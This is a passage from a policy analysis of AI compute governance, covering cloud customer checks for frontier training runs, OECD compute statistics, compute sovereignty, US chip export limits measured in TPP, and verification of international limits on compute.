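3. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants such a configuration, and the customer declares what it is for.
4. Software compares the actual pattern of use with the declaration, and staff follow up unclear cases.

In one study, software trained on data from more than 3,000 workloads distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so real customers' workloads would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large workloads, including ten frontier training runs, and its software misclassified 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the rest, it would correctly flag nine or ten frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other workloads.

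Reinforcement learning has probably made training harder to distinguish from inference since 2024, because a model in this stage of training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does in inference. Some customers may also try to hide what they are doing, or split the work among several providers so that none sees all of it. Providers normally can't inspect customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas inside chips will one day let customers prove specific facts about a run without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

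Some of the largest operators also train models on their own clusters. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Covering internal use would close a legal loophole, but the company would still be checking itself. Customer checks therefore add the most where the developer and the cluster's owner are independent.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. Critics thought that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyber-attacks, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. The rule also left out American customers, although a domestic developer could create the same risks. Heim and colleagues favoured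 including domestic customers but limiting the checks to frontier-scale use.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The revocation removed the order's instruction to report foreign training runs. The identity checks kept part of their legal basis because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

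The OECD also collects information from individual AI developers. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers can choose to answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

The 2025 questionnaire covers how a developer identifies and manages risks, protects its systems, informs the public, governs itself, labels AI-generated content, and supports safety research and wider human interests. It has no section on compute, and a developer can complete it without stating how much compute a model took or where it was trained. The OECD's collection on developers therefore lacks systematic compute figures, and its separate collection on compute includes only those developers that also appear as cloud providers, such as Google.

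The OECD could easily add a question on training compute, but participation is voluntary and the answers are public, so developers that already keep their training compute secret would probably leave it blank. Confidential answers might be more complete, though the OECD would have no power to check them.

The four instruments give a regulator different parts of the picture:

| Instrument | Developer | Model | Training compute | Dates | Cluster |
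|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and documentation (EU) | Yes | Yes | Developer's own figure | Training time | Not expressly |
| Cluster report (revoked US order) | Only if it owns the cluster | No | No | No | Yes |
| Customer checks (proposed by Heim and colleagues) | Yes | No | Upper limit or estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Hiroshima framework | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |

A notification combined with the cloud provider's records would cover every column, and the regulator could compare the provider's figures with the developer's.

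### What statistics can still do

A regulator could use statistics on cluster sizes to work out how many sites it needs to watch. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each. Country A has one cluster of that size and Country B has none. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but that many would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A regulator that relied on the higher figure could overlook every cluster between 38,000 and 60,000 chips.

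The same data would help lawmakers choose a cut-off for compulsory cluster reports. Imagine a country with the following distribution:

| Cut-off (accelerators in one cluster) | Clusters that must report | Clusters not reported that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 32,000 | 12 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off from 100,000 to 32,000 accelerators adds eight reports, all from clusters that could complete a frontier training run in 90 days. Lowering it again to 10,000 adds another 28 reports, but none of these come from clusters that could do so. Without figures on how accelerators are distributed across clusters, lawmakers would have to guess how many reports a cut-off would require and how many relevant clusters it would miss. They would also need to update the figures often, since developers need fewer chips as chips get faster.

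Regulators could also compare what cluster owners declare with independent estimates. Suppose owners report 800,000 accelerators, while an estimate based on import and sales data is 1.2 million. Epoch AI says most of its power estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the same margin applied here, the true number would be between about 860,000 and 1.7 million. The declared total is below this range, so the regulator would have reason to look for missing clusters. There might be an innocent explanation, such as chips in storage or in clusters too small to report.

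However, this comparison can't reliably detect a single hidden cluster in a large country. A cluster of 32,000 chips is less than 3% of a national total of 1.2 million, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The comparison works better in a country with 50,000 chips, where the same cluster would make up most of the total.

### Which additions would help most?

Four more fields would make the OECD's data more useful to a supervisor, but each has a cost.

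| Field | Use for a supervisor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators, by type | Comparing declared and estimated capacity | Companies treat it as a trade secret, and offices may have to withhold many totals |
| Largest connected cluster | Estimating how quickly a large run could finish | Countries must agree on what counts as connected |
| Operator | Knowing whom to ask | Statistical offices can't publish it with a company's confidential figures |
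| Use (training, inference or other work) | Finding clusters that train models | Someone has to monitor or classify customers' work |

The size of the largest connected cluster would be the most useful addition for a supervisor, because that one number distinguishes Country A from Country B. A common definition of a cluster could start from the American order's requirements for location and network speed. To protect companies' confidentiality, statisticians could report the size in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 accelerators and 10,000 to 100,000, although in a country with one large site everyone would still know whose cluster the band described.

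The energy and capacity data that the OECD plans to add could let analysts tell Country A's site from Country B's without asking anyone for a chip count. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1.27 kW of IT power, so Country A's site would need about 127 MW and each of Country B's about 1.3 MW. But the OECD would have to publish the data by site, since the national totals would both be about 127 MW.

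For public clouds, the OECD already records the provider's name from open sources, and it could do the same for private clusters that their owners have announced. To learn about unannounced clusters, a regulator would need its own power to require reports.

Data on use would be the most expensive to collect and the quickest to go out of date, because an operator can switch the same chips between training and inference within a day. Operators could instead report once a year what share of their chip-hours went on training, which would be simpler than monitoring each workload. But if Country A's cluster spent three days on a run of 10^25 FLOP and the rest of the year on inference, its reported training share would be less than 1%.

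## Which decisions between states can national compute figures inform?

Governments make some decisions about AI country by country, such as which foreign-run data centres to allow, how many chips to sell abroad, whether to believe a rival's declaration and which countries' researchers to help. National compute figures are more useful for these decisions than for supervising a single developer. But each decision requires a different figure, and a count of compute by location is often not enough.

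### What a host country can demand

The OECD says that physical jurisdiction over infrastructure lets governments enforce regulatory standards and manage access.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue more fully, alongside their 2023 cloud census, that hosting data centres can give a state influence over AI. Many leading developers are American companies, so the United States has authority over them, and the EU can set conditions for entry to its large market. A country with neither advantage may still host data centres, and every state can enforce its laws on its own territory. A country that hosts chips suitable for training could demand an audit of the algorithms and data before a run begins, and so influence which AI systems reach the world market. A country whose chips suit only inference could decide which finished systems run there. A country with no public cloud AI compute can do neither,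 although a rich one could build its own machines or put diplomatic pressure on the hosts.

The argument is weaker for training than for inference. Distance matters little in training, so a developer that disliked a Swedish audit could run the job in the United States instead. Apart from the United States and China, 15 economies had cloud regions with chips suitable for training in 2023, and ten of them had only one such region, so developers could easily have avoided any single strict host. A host has more influence when the data cannot legally leave the country, when several hosts adopt the same rule, or when a service has to run near its users, as voice assistants do.

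A count of public clouds can also miss countries that are able to regulate. The 2023 census found none of the listed GPUs in Norway, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that the country already required data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. A state can impose such a duty on any data centre in its territory, including private ones that the census did not cover.

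### Location, operator and chip supplier

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the same Oxford team later divided control over compute into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. They used the method of the 2023 census but covered nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe.

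They found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 were in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had hardware for training and nine had only hardware for inference. These are the "hubs" in the press reports mentioned at the start, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the split by operator. Location and operator produce very different results:

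| | AI-equipped cloud regions on its territory | AI-equipped cloud regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| EU (territory) / Europe (companies) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |

By location, the EU has slightly more regions than the United States. But European companies run only six of the 132 regions, so American or Chinese companies must run at least 21 of the EU's 27. American companies run at least 61 regions outside the United States. The last row shows zero because the researchers included no providers from the rest of the world. They acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

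At the third level, most of the accelerators came from NVIDIA, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority of the chips. A European company with a data centre in Europe therefore usually depends on an American supplier and Taiwanese manufacturing. If sovereignty requires data centres that are both located in the country and run by domestic operators, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify.

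The earlier census found regions with V100s in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, while the later study found AI compute in South America only in Brazil. Providers may have withdrawn old machines, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted, so the results are not reliable evidence of a trend from 2023.

Counting regions also gives a small site the same weight as a huge one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) weights data centres by investment instead. The researchers used public sources to compile a list of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value, and 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI use. Domestic companies operated 11% of the total value. The researchers could not identify an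 operator for 36% of the total value, so the true shares could be quite different.

They use the results to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some authority over. International law recognises claims based on territory and claims based on nationality, which can extend to a company's activities abroad. The calculation adds the two:

- 54% of world capacity is in the United States, according to an estimate by Synergy Research Group.
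- American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, or about 22% of the world total.
- Together that makes about 76%.

The 54% describes large cloud companies' data centres, not AI chips. A rough alternative can be calculated from Epoch AI's estimates that the United States has 72% of AI compute and China about 10%. If American companies operate none of the AI compute in China and 56% of it in other foreign countries, the total is 72% + 0.56 × 18% ≈ 82%. Both results measure possible legal claims, but they do not show that the United States could make every operator obey, because host countries have their own claims and would expect to negotiate.

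### What a foreign provider can refuse

Suppose an American provider opens a data centre in Chile and rents it to a French developer. Chile can make registration a condition of operating, inspect the site, require reports on power and chips, and fine the provider or close the site if it breaks the law. Many governments now go further. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that insist on full control of a cloud's operations and governance, and in some cases on majority local ownership.

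Chile cannot release the provider from American law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. China's National Intelligence Law similarly obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. If Chilean law forbids a disclosure that American law requires, the provider has to break one of the two laws or wait for the governments to resolve the conflict. Chile also cannot make the provider install newer chips, or stop the French developer from moving its next training run to another country.

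A host can reduce this exposure by choosing a different provider, but that may cost more. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the Act would shield sensitive work from the American and Chinese laws, but services would cost more and, in the near term, be less capable. American companies also sell "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often only rearrange a country's dependencies.

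The OECD's count by location therefore supports part of its claim about jurisdiction, because it shows where a government has territorial authority over public cloud sites with AI chips. To judge how useful that authority is, the government also needs to know who operates each site and whether customers could easily go elsewhere. The OECD's software already queries each provider separately, so the OECD could publish zones by the operator's nationality with little extra work.

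### When a national figure becomes a legal limit

The supplier's government has a different kind of power, because it can block chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which for the first time limited the number of advanced chips that many countries could import from American companies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs for each country that was neither a close ally nor under an arms embargo. A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy could double its limit to 100,000.

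Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that officials would normally approve a licence below the limit and would refuse one above it. A small difference in the running total could therefore decide whether a shipment went ahead.

A limit expressed simply as a number of chips would have favoured whoever bought the fastest ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, set the allocations in total processing performance (TPP) instead. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For most of the countries concerned, the rule allowed 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. The conversion into H100s takes two steps:

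1. TPP of one H100: 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800.
2. Chips within the limit: 790 million ÷ 15,800 = 50,000.

Using the 8-bit speed gives the same TPP for one chip, because 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in Biden's earlier order on reporting clusters. It also adjusts for newer chips. A GB200 accelerator performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. The same limit would have covered only 19,750 of them.

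The limit was too high to rule out frontier training. If one owner had run all 50,000 H100s as a single cluster, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The rule did restrict the scale of a country's whole industry, since the chips at Colossus 2 alone are equivalent to about 22 times the limit.

To apply a limit like this, officials need records that no national compute statistic contains:

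- the model, number and TPP of the chips in each shipment
- the date and the country of destination
- the buyer, and the headquarters of its parent company
- whether an exemption applies.

Even a complete count of a country's chips would not have shown how much of its limit the country had used, because the limit did not cover every chip. Purchases by companies that the US government had approved as "validated end users" were exempt. The limit also applied to exports during a set period rather than chips already in the country, so machines bought in 2024 did not count towards it.

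Licensing records could supply the running total, and BIS set up an online dashboard for the allocations. An outside estimate would have been much too rough. If analysts estimated a country's imports at 50,000 H100s and could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, as with Epoch AI's power estimates, the true number would be between about 36,000 and 70,000. The OECD's zone data are even less useful to a licensing officer because they do not show quantities.

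The limits never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Department of Commerce announced it was withdrawing the rule and promised a replacement. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". A year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule had not been formally rescinded, but BIS was not enforcing it. The older licence requirements for China and similar destinations remained in force.

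American policy has since moved from national totals to individual sales. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export certain advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters must meet conditions on supply, security and testing. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the change to a 25% tariff that applies when the chips pass through the United States. Together they carry out President Trump's plan to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 and similar chips in return for a quarter of the revenue.

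A buyer's nationality can now matter more than its location. The law firm Pillsbury notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence when a buyer outside China has its headquarters or parent company there. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia could fail to get chips that a Malaysian-owned one might receive. A government that wants to predict its chip supply would learn more from a breakdown of its data centres by owner than from the total.

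### Declarations and verification

The calls in 2026 to pace the development of frontier models raise the question of how states would check compliance with an agreed limit. In a statistical declaration, a state reports on itself. A state that secretly broke the agreement would also falsify its declaration, so verification needs evidence that the declaring state does not control.

Voluntary openness has already failed even with no treaty at stake, when Chinese owners withheld their leading supercomputers from the Top500 list. Richardson and colleagues also warn that some states deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially sensitive ones such as supercomputers.

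How much a national total helps depends on what the states agree to limit.

| Agreed limit | What a national total adds | Evidence from outside the declaring state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in each country | The quantity under the limit | Chipmakers' sales records, other countries' customs data, inspections by foreign officials |
| Construction of new data centres | A rough starting point | Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power equipment |
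| Size of the largest training run | Almost nothing | Records from foreign cloud operators, inspections of clusters, tamper-resistant monitoring of chips |

A limit on training runs would be the hardest to verify, because a state could comply for most of the year and then use the same machines to break the limit for a month. Regulators have no independent way to check the training compute that developers report, and checking a rival state's developers would be even harder.

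Even a limit on the number of chips would leave a lot of room for cheating. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The difference, 1.31 million, would be enough for about 40 clusters of 32,000 chips, each able to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An inspector with only trade and sales data could not tell whether those clusters existed. Satellite images would narrow the range by revealing the larger sites, since 32,000 H100s need about 41 MW of IT power. However, the owner could spread the chips among ordinary data centres.

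Companies that operate data centres abroad might provide some of the missing evidence. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records and verify AI companies' commitments about how they use compute. An American operator in Saudi Arabia could confirm how many chips a site has without relying on Saudi officials. But neither China nor the United States would readily accept the other's companies as neutral witnesses, and few countries host operators from both. In the dataset, American companies were the only operators with identifiable investment in 26 countries and Chinese companies in eight, while five countries had a mixture. The method would also be least useful inside the United States and China, where most of the compute is located and domestic companies normally run it.

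An OECD baseline would help in more modest ways. States that want to limit chips have to agree on what counts as an accelerator and how to count one chip model in terms of another, and the OECD has experience in negotiating common definitions. The cloud data come from providers' listings rather than a government survey, so if a state declared that it had no chips newer than the A100 while a provider offered H200s there, anyone could spot the contradiction. The software also queries Chinese providers, so this check works for parts of China's public cloud. The check would not reveal a private or military cluster.

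The baseline would need frequent updates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, and companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion into data centres. A figure accurate when negotiations began could be badly out of date by the time states signed.

China's absence from the OECD is a more basic limitation. The organisation can publish data about China, but it can't subject China to a peer review or bind it to a definition. Chinese officials would also have little reason to accept figures from a body in which China has no vote. An agreement among OECD members could still use the organisation's statistics, and it would include the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. But it would leave out China, which has the second-largest share, and Chinese participation would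 probably be American negotiators' main reason to accept a limit. An agreement that included China would need definitions and inspections from a body to which both China and the United States belonged.

### Sharing compute with countries that have little

Governments could also use national figures to decide who should benefit from pooled compute, machines that several countries pay for and share. According to the World Bank, high-income countries hosted 86% of the Top500 supercomputers in June 2025 and 97% of the list's computing capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 3% of the machines and 1% of the capacity, although they are home to 48% of the world's people. Chinese machines missing from the list inflate the 97%, but they do not change the poorer countries' position much.

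Supporters of pooling compute want it for more than research. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries other than the United States and China should share enough compute to have a fallback, because otherwise whoever controls the machines can disregard those countries' rules when it matters most. The European programme behind LUMI and JUPITER is the obvious precedent, but its members are wealthy and share a legal system, advantages that many other groups of countries lack.

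The OECD's count can show which countries have no advanced chips in the public clouds it covers. This is a reasonable first list of candidates for help, but a poor measure of need. Based on the 2023 census, it would have included Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which could both afford to build or rent what they wanted. The Decoder describes start-ups in Kenya that work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. They can already reach the chips over the internet, so price is at least as much of an obstacle as location. A computer scientist at the University of Córdoba in Argentina works with outdated chips in a converted classroom, and a new commercial cloud region in Buenos Aires would help him only if his university could pay for it.

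To plan a shared cluster, governments would need to know how many hours of computing researchers want, what they can pay and how long they wait for access. Suppose ten countries share 2,000 accelerators that are available 80% of the time. The cluster would supply 2,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 14 million GPU-hours a year. That would give 1,000 research groups 14,000 hours each, or support about 21 projects that each use 500 GPUs for eight weeks. The partners have to choose between broad access and large projects, and they can't learn from a count of zones which their researchers need more.

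The project's success would not show up in the count either, because a cluster that governments own is not part of the public cloud. If the OECD extended its count to publicly owned machines, only the host country's figure would rise, even if researchers in the other nine countries used 90% of the hours. Figures broken down by users' country would solve this problem, and the operator of a shared cluster could easily supply them, since it has to allocate the hours anyway.

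The OECD accepts that a country may do well without hosting much compute. It advises against treating its results as a definitive measure of success. It also mentions regional partnerships, which give access to compute abroad, as an alternative to a national supercomputer.

### Do rankings encourage a race to build?

Critics of published comparisons could reasonably use this advice against the OECD. The organisation relies on peer pressure, and governments dislike ranking near the bottom of a table. If the table counts chips by location, the simplest way to move up is to attract a data centre, whether or not local researchers can use it. The British government already cites world rankings in its compute roadmap. Lehdonvirta has compared future "compute producers" with oil-producing states, which may encourage politicians to think their countries need their own compute.

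Such a race would be expensive for poorer countries. *AI Compute Sovereignty* notes that attracting data centres can make the supply of computing more secure, but also uses more energy, water and land. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with the global south, focuses on compute because it has a heavier physical footprint than data, models or rules. The investment may also fail. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, 12% of projects had reported major setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than AI sovereignty.

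Defenders of the statistics can reply that the race began without them. The companies that will spend $670 billion this year are competing for customers and better models, and no OECD table would have changed their plans much. If the OECD published nothing, governments would still compare themselves with others, using worse figures. A government that believed the commercial ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates second, which apparently counts planned data centres, might think it was much further behind than it was.

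Good figures could discourage unnecessary building by showing a ministry that its researchers could rent chips in a neighbouring country. But the present data would only partly serve this purpose, because they do not include price, quantity or spare capacity.

The reply is convincing about industry, which accounts for most of the spending. It is less convincing about governments with small budgets, which are more likely to respond to an international comparison and to regret an idle data centre. There is little direct evidence that a ranking has led any of them to build one. The OECD could still lower the risk by publishing rental prices and researchers' waiting times alongside the number of zones, so that a country that successfully rents compute abroad would not look like a failure.
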